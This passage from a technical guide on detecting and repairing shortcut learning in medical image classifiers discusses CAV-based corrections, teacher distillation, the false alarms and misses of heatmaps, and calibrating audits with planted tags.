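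| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | |
| First tree | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Tree after the clinician's changes | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Tree with another heart channel | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

The paper concludes that channels without a clinical meaning can be removed while keeping the performance. That is true of the tree, but the network still has all its channels and weights, and the rejected collarbone channels still feed into its every prediction. If one of them had responded to a text tag, deleting it from the tree would have hidden the problem from the reader without making patients safer.

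The differences between the trees are also tiny. The training set had 400 images, half of them with an effusion, and the percentages are consistent with counts out of 200 per class. The clinician's changes therefore led the tree to classify one more healthy image correctly, while its disagreements with the network rose from 7 to 12. *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) lists the edited tree's 94.8% accuracy as training accuracy, so these are not results on new patients. With 512 channels and so few images, many trees will probably fit about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network follows the same rules as the tree.

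Muting gives a less comfortable picture of the channels without a clinical meaning. The tree built only from channels that almost never matched any anatomy had done little better than guessing, which made such channels look useless. But when Ngan and colleagues ran the network itself on selected channels, they got these accuracies:

| Channels left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 96.2% |
| The 19% matched to anatomy | 94.3% |
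| The other 81% | 93.0% |
| Random unmatched channels, as many as the matched ones | about 78% |

The matched channels were more useful per channel, and the random sets make that comparison fair. Together, though, the unmatched channels were almost sufficient on their own, because a network can use information spread thinly over hundreds of channels, which a tree with a few conditions can't. An unlisted shortcut cue would also most likely be in the unmatched channels, but this study couldn't test that because its images had no artefacts.

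Some of the low accuracies may overstate how much information was lost. Muting most of a layer greatly reduces the input to later layers, which can push nearly all predictions to the same side of the threshold and bring accuracy close to 50% even if the network still ranks patients well. With only the channels for the collarbones and the lower outer corners of the lungs switched on, accuracy was 54.8%, although doctors look for fluid in those corners. Reporting the AUC as well would show whether the information was missing.

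To get the clinician's changes into a network, Ngan and colleagues trained a new network to reproduce the edited tree's answers. It reached 93.8% on the 80 validation images, and a version with only four channels in an added last convolutional layer did about as well. However, this training doesn't ensure that the network reaches its answers the way the tree does. If tags had been present and had correlated with the tree's answers, the network could have learned to read the tags. The researchers had not yet tested it on images from other sources.

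### Repairing the network along the cue's direction

Once a CAV describes the cue, the projection used to test the network can also correct it. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of such corrections. The simplest, P-ClArC, applies the projection to every image and requires no further training. The reactive version applies it only under a condition, such as when the CAV detects the cue.

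RR-ClArC (for "right reason") retrains the network briefly with a penalty for responding to the cue's direction. If $S$ is the class score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta\,(\nabla_a S \cdot h)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\nabla_a S$ lists how fast the score changes with each activation.

In the invented example, $\nabla_a S$ is the list of weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), and its product with $h$ is 0.64. Changing the letter channel's weight from 0.5 to −0.3 brings the product to zero. The tagged image then scores 0.35, the same as the average clean image, because the letter channel now cancels what the tag adds to the metal channel. The image with screws scores 1.35, which is 1.00 above the clean average, the same margin as before the repair. Projection had left it only 0.04 above. Retraining can keep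 the evidence from the screws because it can change the weights.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* compares these corrections for a ResNet-50 and three added cues. Each cell lists the accuracy on clean test images, then the accuracy after adding the cue to test images of every class.

| | Microscope circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
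| P-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.79 |

Plain projection made the network much less dependent on all three cues, but it also harmed valid features. With the timestamp direction removed, accuracy on clean images fell from 0.97 to 0.83. The corrected network did better on images with a timestamp than on images without one, so the correction must have interfered with how it classified clean images. The paper calls this collateral damage and attributes it to valid features that share the cue's direction, as the screws did in the example.

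The reactive version avoided the loss on clean images, mostly because it doesn't alter them. It still applies the full projection to the images it corrects, and accuracy with the microscope circle was still only 0.60. It also depends on the detector, which may miss a tag in an unfamiliar font or trigger an unnecessary correction on an image with screws.

RR-ClArC did best on images with the cue and lost at most one percentage point on clean ones. Its remaining shortfall for the microscope circle (0.76 against 0.87) may be partly because the black area covers some of the skin. Projection did better in a network for heart tracings with added static noise, where it cut the false-positive rate on noisy recordings from 43% to 2%, compared with 9% for RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC also requires a suitable $\beta$, because too small a penalty may do nothing and too large a one can damage valid features, as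 projection does.

### Learning from a teacher that never saw the cue

The ClArC methods need a direction for each cue. Boland and colleagues instead train a teacher network on a small set of images without the cue. The teacher then guides a student network trained on the large, biased dataset. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to match another's predictions.

Both networks have linear probes on their intermediate layers. The student's loss adds up how far its probes' predictions differ from the teacher's:

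$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the student's and teacher's predicted class probabilities at layer $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree. If the teacher gives a 60% probability of disease, a student probe that gives 95% adds 0.33 to the loss, while one that gives 65% adds only 0.005. The loss therefore mainly penalizes the early overconfidence that shortcut cues tend to produce.

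The teacher learned from 20% of the training images, unmodified, and the student from the other 80%, where the added cue always accompanied the disease. The table shows results for pneumothorax in CheXpert, with ordinary training before the arrow and distillation after it. The gap is again the difference between sensitivity with the cue and without it.

| Cue | Gap | AUC, no cue in test images | AUC, another institution |
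|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.000 → 0.377 | 0.491 → 0.741 | 0.461 → 0.733 |
| Fixed square | 1.000 → 0.079 | 0.599 → 0.749 | 0.548 → 0.759 |
| Random square | 0.991 → 0.035 | 0.704 → 0.763 | 0.688 → 0.763 |

A network trained entirely on clean images scored 0.754 on the clean test set and 0.737 at the other institution, so distillation recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The gap was a little larger on skin lesions, where the AUC without the cue was between 0.767 and 0.807, compared with 0.811 for the network trained on clean images.

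Guidance at the intermediate layers was essential. When the student matched only the teacher's final output, the gaps were 0.831 for noise, 0.662 for the fixed square and 0.424 for the random one. Guiding five randomly chosen layers worked about as well as guiding all 17.

A network that misses the disease equally often with and without the cue also has a small gap, so a small gap isn't enough by itself. With a teacher trained only on everyday photographs, the gap for noise was 0.285, smaller than with the specialist teacher. But the student's AUC on test images with the cue in both classes was also lower, at 0.633 compared with 0.689 with the specialist teacher.

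The teacher's own AUC is the natural benchmark for how much the student gains from the biased images, since a student that merely copied its teacher would also ignore the cue. Assembling the clean set is also difficult, because the teacher will pass on any cue left in it unnoticed. A teacher trained on only 56 skin images still reduced the bias substantially, so the set can at least be small enough to inspect by hand.

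### Checking the repaired network

A repair aimed at one cue leaves the others available. For example, a network that can no longer use the timestamps in HyperKvasir may rely more on the insertion tubes, and this could not be detected from an accuracy of 0.96 on timestamped images. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* therefore treats correction as a cycle, with a new evaluation and, if necessary, a new search after each repair.

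The auditor should start by fitting new probes and CAVs, because retraining changes the activations. An old CAV may miss the tag in the repaired network only because the tag's direction has moved. The network may also still encode the tag without using it, so a new probe can detect the tag even if the repair worked.

She should then repeat the feature maps, the class activation maps and the clustering of relevances to look for regions that have become more prominent. Heatmaps alone are a poor measure of success. In the ResNet-50 with timestamps, 34% of the relevance still lay on the timestamp after RR-ClArC, against 18% after plain projection, yet RR-ClArC gave better accuracy on both kinds of test image.

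Scores based on the cue's direction can also be misleading. One of them, TCAV, is the share of images with the cue whose class score rises when their activations are moved along the CAV. Values far from 0.5 suggest reliance on the cue. For the brightness cue, projection reduced TCAV's distance from 0.5 only from 0.33 to 0.30, although accuracy on brightened images rose from 0.44 to 0.76. RR-ClArC reduced the distance to zero, but that method trains the model to suppress the gradient used to compute TCAV.

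The image tests from the previous section are therefore the most important to repeat, for every known cue and not just the repaired one. Suppose that before the repair, erasing a text tag lowered the mean prediction by 0.30 and erasing a side marker lowered it by 0.05. If the figures afterwards are 0.02 and 0.18, the network now relies mainly on the side marker instead of the text tag, so one shortcut has replaced another. The total effect is smaller, but patients whose images have a side marker are worse off than before.

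She should also check clean images that contain something resembling the cue separately, because an average over all clean images can hide damage to a small group. If the repair targeted text, for example, she could check radiographs that show screws. All these checks need images that she did not use to choose the layer, the CAV or the penalty strength. Otherwise she may be selecting a repair that only suits her test images.

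## When feature maps miss a cue or raise a false alarm

Feature maps, heatmaps and probe scores can make a cue stand out when the network doesn't rely on it (a false alarm) or fail to reveal a cue that the network does rely on (a miss). Controlled experiments have produced both errors, some of them with methods that many auditors use by default.

### Conspicuous features that carry no information

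Relevance methods are supposed to highlight what contributed to a network's output, not whatever activates it most strongly. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether they do, using 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In one version of the dataset, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a balanced version it appeared on half of each, and a third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained small CNNs on each version and measured the AUC on all three:

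| Trained on | Tested on 80/20 | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row used the watermark, while those in the second row didn't need it. The researchers computed heatmaps with five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the image.

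This ratio was about 2 for all three groups when the test image had a watermark, and about 1 when it didn't. If heatmaps showed what a network had learned, the ratio would have been high mainly for the first group. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network was trained on the 80/20 or the balanced images explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was consistently a little higher for the 80/20 networks, but the difference is far too small to judge a single network by. A plain edge filter, which uses no network, produced much the same pattern.

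The highest ratios came from networks trained on images without watermarks. An auditor who saw those heatmaps would probably conclude, wrongly, that the training data contained a shortcut. This is only partly a false alarm, because the unfamiliar watermark did disturb the networks' predictions, lowering their AUC from 0.898 to 0.847 on the 80/20 test images.

Some of the effect comes from the arithmetic. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline, usually a black image, by an average gradient. If that gradient is 0.2 everywhere, a white pixel of 0.95 gets an importance of 0.19 and a dark one of 0.10 gets 0.02. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. Accuracy was about the same, but Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than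 without it. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave it more, so they probably respond to edges. Repeating Integrated Gradients with a white or grey baseline is a similar check for a network that is already trained.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles scored an AUC of 0.968 on similar images and 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Only Deconvolution reacted differently to the networks that used lightness as a shortcut.

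The experiments covered one basic CNN design with default settings and did not include Grad-CAM or raw feature maps. The researchers also took absolute values, which mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it. Still, the results from Clark and colleagues make it hard to treat a bright tag in a heatmap as evidence of a shortcut without a comparison. The best comparison is a network trained on images in which the tag is equally common in both classes. If its heatmaps look the same, the original heatmaps provide little evidence that the first network relies on the tag. Comparing the heatmaps with the output of an edge filter is a substitute that takes less compute.

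### Importance in places the network cannot see

CAM-family heatmaps can make a more blatant error by highlighting a region the model cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a CNN that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the methods they tested could still give that part positive scores.

Grad-CAM can raise a false alarm because it gives each channel a single weight for all positions. Suppose a channel has four cells, and the gradients of the score are 0.6 and 0.2 for the upper two and zero for the lower two, which the network ignores. The channel's weight is the average, 0.2. If a text tag produces an activation of 3.0 in a lower cell, the heatmap shows 0.6 there, although deleting the tag would not change the score. *MetaCAM* (2023) points out that averaging can even reverse a sign. If the gradients in the lower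 cells are −0.1, the average is still positive at 0.15, so a tag that lowers the score appears as evidence for the class.

This error can't occur in a network like DenseNet-169, because the last layer's gradients are the same at every position. It can occur in a VGG-16, whose final layers weight each position separately, and in Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, instead of by the channel's average gradient, avoids the error.

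A broader check is to replace the network's weights with random ones and compute the heatmap again. Regions that stay bright can't be evidence of something the network learned. *RoentMod* cites studies in which saliency maps stayed nearly identical after the weights were randomized.

### A harmless cue that accompanies a harmful one

Linear probes and CAVs can pick up whatever appears alongside a cue. If images with timestamps also contain a black microscope circle, an auditor may blame the timestamp when the model's shortcut involves only the circle.

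*ICON decomposition* analyses all the listed cues and the diagnosis together. It uses partial least squares to find combinations of cues that vary most closely with a layer's activations, then divides the variance each combination explains among the individual cues. It starts with the cue that has the largest weight and counts only the additional variance that each later cue explains.

In an invented example, a network's output has a correlation of 0.8 with the circle and is related to the timestamp only through the circle. If the circle and timestamp have a correlation of 0.95, the output's correlation with the timestamp is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Analysed separately, the circle explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance and the timestamp 0.76² = 58%, so the network appears to use both. If the circle is entered into the analysis first, the timestamp explains an additional 0%.

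The researchers tested this on ISIC2019 skin images. They removed 795 images that had a microscope circle, then added artificial circles to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas and trained a VGG-16 at each of ten rates. The circle improved accuracy on similar test images by 0.2 percentage points at the 10% rate and by 7.0 points at the 90% rate. The share ICON assigned to the circle in the final output rose from about 0% in the clean network to 43%.

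They also ran two tests for false alarms. In the first, they gave the clean network audit images in which circles and melanoma were correlated, at 0.30 to 0.94. In the second, they took the network trained with circles on 40% of the melanomas and gave it images that paired the circles with timestamps, which no training image had contained. In both tests, the share in the last two layers should be zero. The percentages are shares of the total score over nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, so an even split would give each about 5.6%.

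| Method | Circle, clean network | Timestamp, never in training |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Linear probe | Up to 12%, rising with the correlation | Rises with the correlation |
| CAV from a classifier | High and erratic | 0.5% to 11% |
| CAV from a difference of means | High and erratic | About 9% |

ICON also did well in a simulation with 100 concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the image. In the layer before the output, its average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. On brain scans, its results suggested that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers was mostly recognising people's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data balanced by sex, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

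The rule that suppresses false alarms can also cause misses, because it assigns shared variance to the stronger variable. If a text tag nearly always accompanies the disease, the variance they share may be credited to the diagnosis, even if the network responds to the tag. ICON also assumes that the network encodes cues linearly, and it can't identify cues that aren't on the list it is given. It does report how much variance the listed variables leave unexplained, which was about 22% of the output variance in a network that predicts age from brain scans.

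Auditors who use ordinary probes can avoid much of the problem by pasting timestamps onto a random half of the audit images. The timestamps are then unrelated to both circles and diagnoses, so the probe has to detect the timestamp itself.

### Channels with several meanings

A single channel can respond to unrelated things. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs whose channel 1660 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflower. One explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has channels. Sharing a channel rarely causes confusion when the two features seldom appear in the same image.

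When a channel responds to more than one feature, an auditor who looks only at its top images may miss one of them. Such a channel can also make a class activation map harder to interpret. If it responds to both text and screws, and has a high weight because screws indicate an abnormality, the map will also highlight text tags.

Hesse and colleagues detect such channels by looking one layer back. They compute how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the channel's activation, separately for the images of two classes, and compare the two lists by cosine similarity. Suppose three earlier channels contribute (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) when the image has text and (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) when it has screws. The similarity is

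$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3}{0.927 \times 0.860} \approx 0.29$$

which is below their threshold of 0.5, so the channel probably has two meanings. For clocks and cauliflower the similarity was 0.47. They then split such channels in two without changing the network's output. On average, the half meant for a given class had 114% to 125% of the original activation on that class's images, and the other half was slightly negative.

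Their method needs class labels, which is awkward for shortcut cues because tagged and untagged images can belong to the same class. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes the positions where a channel is most active, clusters the previous layer's contributions there, and creates one subunit per cluster. The subunits always add up to the original activation, whereas sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative, only approximate it. A cue that activates the channel weakly may not be among the most active positions and so may not get its own subunit.

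### Cues that leave no spot on the map

A diffuse cue can change a prediction without changing the plot an auditor sees. Suppose a class activation map has values from 0.2 to 1.2, and a scanner's brightness adds 0.5 to every cell. The score rises by 0.5, which can raise a probability from 50% to 62%. But if the plotting program scales each map to its own range, the plots with and without the added brightness are identical. Comparing the unscaled averages for images from different scanners would reveal the difference.

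Other diffuse cues change the activations on the anatomy itself. In the earlier example of an edge filter, a bone edge where brightness goes from 0.40 to 0.50 gives an activation of 0.30. If another scanner sharpens its images so that the same edge goes from 0.38 to 0.52, the activation is 0.42. A network could use this difference to recognise the scanner, and its heatmap would be bright on the bone, where a radiologist would hope to see it. The map would not show whether the network was using the bone's shape or its sharpness. Similarly, a map centred on the optic disc could not have shown that the glaucoma networks were sensitive to the size of the visible disc.

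People may not be able to see the cue at all. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), the paper that introduced OSCAR, cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from several types of medical image, although experts could not. Earlier work by the same researchers found that Alzheimer's classifiers used sex and race as shortcuts in MRI scans. They detected these shortcuts by comparing heatmaps, as OSCAR does, because people could not interpret the cues by looking at them.

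Localised cues can also be missed if they are rare or change position. If 2% of radiographs have a tag, someone who views the heatmaps of 50 random images has a 36% chance of seeing no tag. Averaging the heatmaps of the whole dataset doesn't solve this, because it dilutes the tag to a fiftieth of its strength. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that summaries of a whole dataset often miss infrequent shortcuts, and Achara and colleagues make the same point about cues that vary in position. Even clustering can fail, as it did with the HyperKvasir timestamp, whose channels were not outliers.

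### Two early tests with planted cues

In 2022 and 2023, two groups planted shortcuts and measured how often explanations revealed them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand radiographs labelled by stage of bone growth, knee radiographs labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

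To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that switched to the cue's class, which they called the spurious score. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The table shows results for tagged images.

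| Method | Hands, shortcut network | Hands, clean network | Dogs, shortcut network | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods found the tag, but they also marked it in networks that did not use it. For the dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better in the clean network than in the one with the shortcut. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background. TCAV, which uses CAVs, raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only when someone had thought to test for them, and it missed the blur even when someone tested for it.

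The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5. People who saw only the predictions of a network with a shortcut gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or the most influential training images gave it a median of 3. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with the heatmaps and training images.

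In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested a wider range of methods on CheXpert radiographs with and without an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. They mainly measured the share of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% most important in the image.

SHAP did very well on the tag but poorly on the lines. The version tested hides groups of pixels and records how the output changes, much like the covering tests described earlier, which may be why it did better than gradient-based methods. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own explanations, gave the most balanced results and was the only method to make the lines recognisable. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the cue.

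Sun and colleagues counted only images whose prediction flipped when they added or removed the cue. This ensures that the cue mattered, but makes results from the clean networks hard to interpret. If a tag flips a prediction in a network that never saw tags, highlighting the tag is arguably correct. The restriction also means that the test provides little evidence about cues that shift a prediction without flipping it.

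Neither study included networks trained on a tag that was common but uninformative, as most real side markers are. Clark and colleagues later added that condition, and heatmaps did worst under it. They used Gradient SHAP, which relies on gradients, so their results don't contradict the good scores for the version of SHAP that hides pixels. For concept methods, ICON showed that TCAV's low false-alarm rate from 2022 did not hold up when cues were correlated.

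### Rulers in neck radiographs

These errors are hard to identify in practice. In *Does predictive accuracy reflect anatomical attention in CVM staging?*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge skeletal maturity from the shape of the neck vertebrae. They used 708 radiographs from three manufacturers' machines for training and validation, and 200 from a fourth manufacturer's for testing. The heatmaps frequently highlighted rulers and bands of light at the edge of the image, whether or not the network had classified the case correctly. The researchers considered this a possible sign of shortcut learning.

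The pattern fits that explanation, since a shortcut gives right answers only when the cue agrees with the label. But it fits a false alarm equally well, because a ruler is a high-contrast object whether or not the network uses it. The published examples come from the fourth manufacturer. If that manufacturer's rulers look different from those in the training images, they resemble the watermark in Clark and colleagues' third group, which got the highest importance of all. The researchers judged the maps by eye. They did not count how often rulers stood out, or cover the rulers to see whether the predictions changed.

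Their accuracy figures offer a little more evidence, because they also trained networks on images cropped to the neck:

| | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, fourth manufacturer | Swin Transformer, validation | Swin Transformer, fourth manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Cropped | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Cropping left validation accuracy unchanged, so rulers and other surroundings were apparently not needed to reach it. Networks trained on whole images could still have used rulers. Cropping also enlarges the vertebrae, which could have improved accuracy enough to offset the loss of a shortcut.

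The networks also performed poorly. Of the 200 test images, 70 belonged to the fourth of the six stages, so always answering "stage 4" would be right 35% of the time, about as often as the transformer was. Training accuracy was close to 100%, which suggests that the networks had largely memorised their training images. Such networks are likely to produce odd heatmaps even without a shortcut. The study by Jiang and colleagues gives good reason to test whether the networks rely on the rulers, but it is not evidence that they do.

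### The case for using maps anyway

Defenders of these methods can reply that a map only has to suggest what to test. Computing heatmaps for a few hundred images takes minutes, and checking a false alarm takes one covering experiment. A missed shortcut may harm patients, so many false alarms are worth tolerating. The planted-cue tests show that maps often succeed when the cue is visible and the auditor has it in mind. Even when the cue is unknown, explanations may contain information that people miss. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to Adebayo and colleagues, found that explanations often carry substantial information about a network's reliance on a planted cue, but in forms that human viewers usually can't perceive.

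This is a good argument for looking at maps, but only if they reveal something useful. A heatmap that highlights every high-contrast object flags the same cues as an edge filter or a text recogniser, which take less compute and don't require the network. Tolerating false alarms also doesn't prevent misses. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the maps has learned very little about scanner noise, and may stop looking. Maps seem most useful for choosing which visible cues to test first, as long as the auditor also tests brightness, sharpness and scanner type regardless of what the maps show.

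### Measuring the error rates with a planted tag

How well an audit works depends on the images, the network and the people involved, so the most reliable error rates are those an auditor measures herself. She can plant a tag in her own dataset, train networks on it and run her usual procedure on them.

She starts by removing or covering existing tags. A colleague then adds an artificial tag at several rates and trains about ten networks at each rate, with different random starts. The conditions should include a dataset without tags, one with the tag in half the images in each class, and several with the tag only in positive images. The second condition matters most for false alarms, because tags are common in those networks' training data but don't help predict the class.

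The colleague next measures each network's spurious score. If a network calls 200 untagged images normal, but calls 176 of them abnormal when the tag is added, the score is 0.88. This is necessary because planting a tag doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds of 0.85 and 0.1 are a reasonable choice.

The auditor then examines the networks without knowing which is which, and says for each whether she thinks it relies on a shortcut, and on what. She should fix her criteria in advance. Once she has found the tag in one network, she will look for it in all the others, so it helps to use several reviewers or a different cue for each batch. These are invented results:

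| Tag in training images | Networks | Typical spurious score | Judged to rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Half of both classes | 10 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 20% of positives | 10 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 50% of positives | 10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| All positives | 10 | 0.99 | 9 |

If every network falls on the same side of the thresholds as its group's typical score, the procedure detects 18 of the 20 networks that rely on the tag (90%) and wrongly flags 8 of the 20 clean ones (40%). The networks at 20% partly rely on the tag, so she should report them separately.

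As in the search for rare tags, the false-alarm rate largely determines what an alarm is worth. If she thinks beforehand that a real network has a 20% chance of relying on its text tags, the probability after an alarm is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = 0.36$$

It would be 0.82 with a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 40%. These rates are uncertain when only a few networks are tested. Even if she flagged none of 20 clean networks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

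The rates also apply only to cues that resemble the planted one. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous planted cues make explanation methods look better than they are, because the methods favour conspicuous features anyway. She should repeat the exercise with a faint grey tag about as bright as the surrounding tissue, and with a slight blur over the whole image. If she detects nine out of ten white tags but only two out of ten blurs, finding no cues in real images is some evidence that the model isn't relying on text, but almost no evidence that it isn't relying on scanner differences such as blur.
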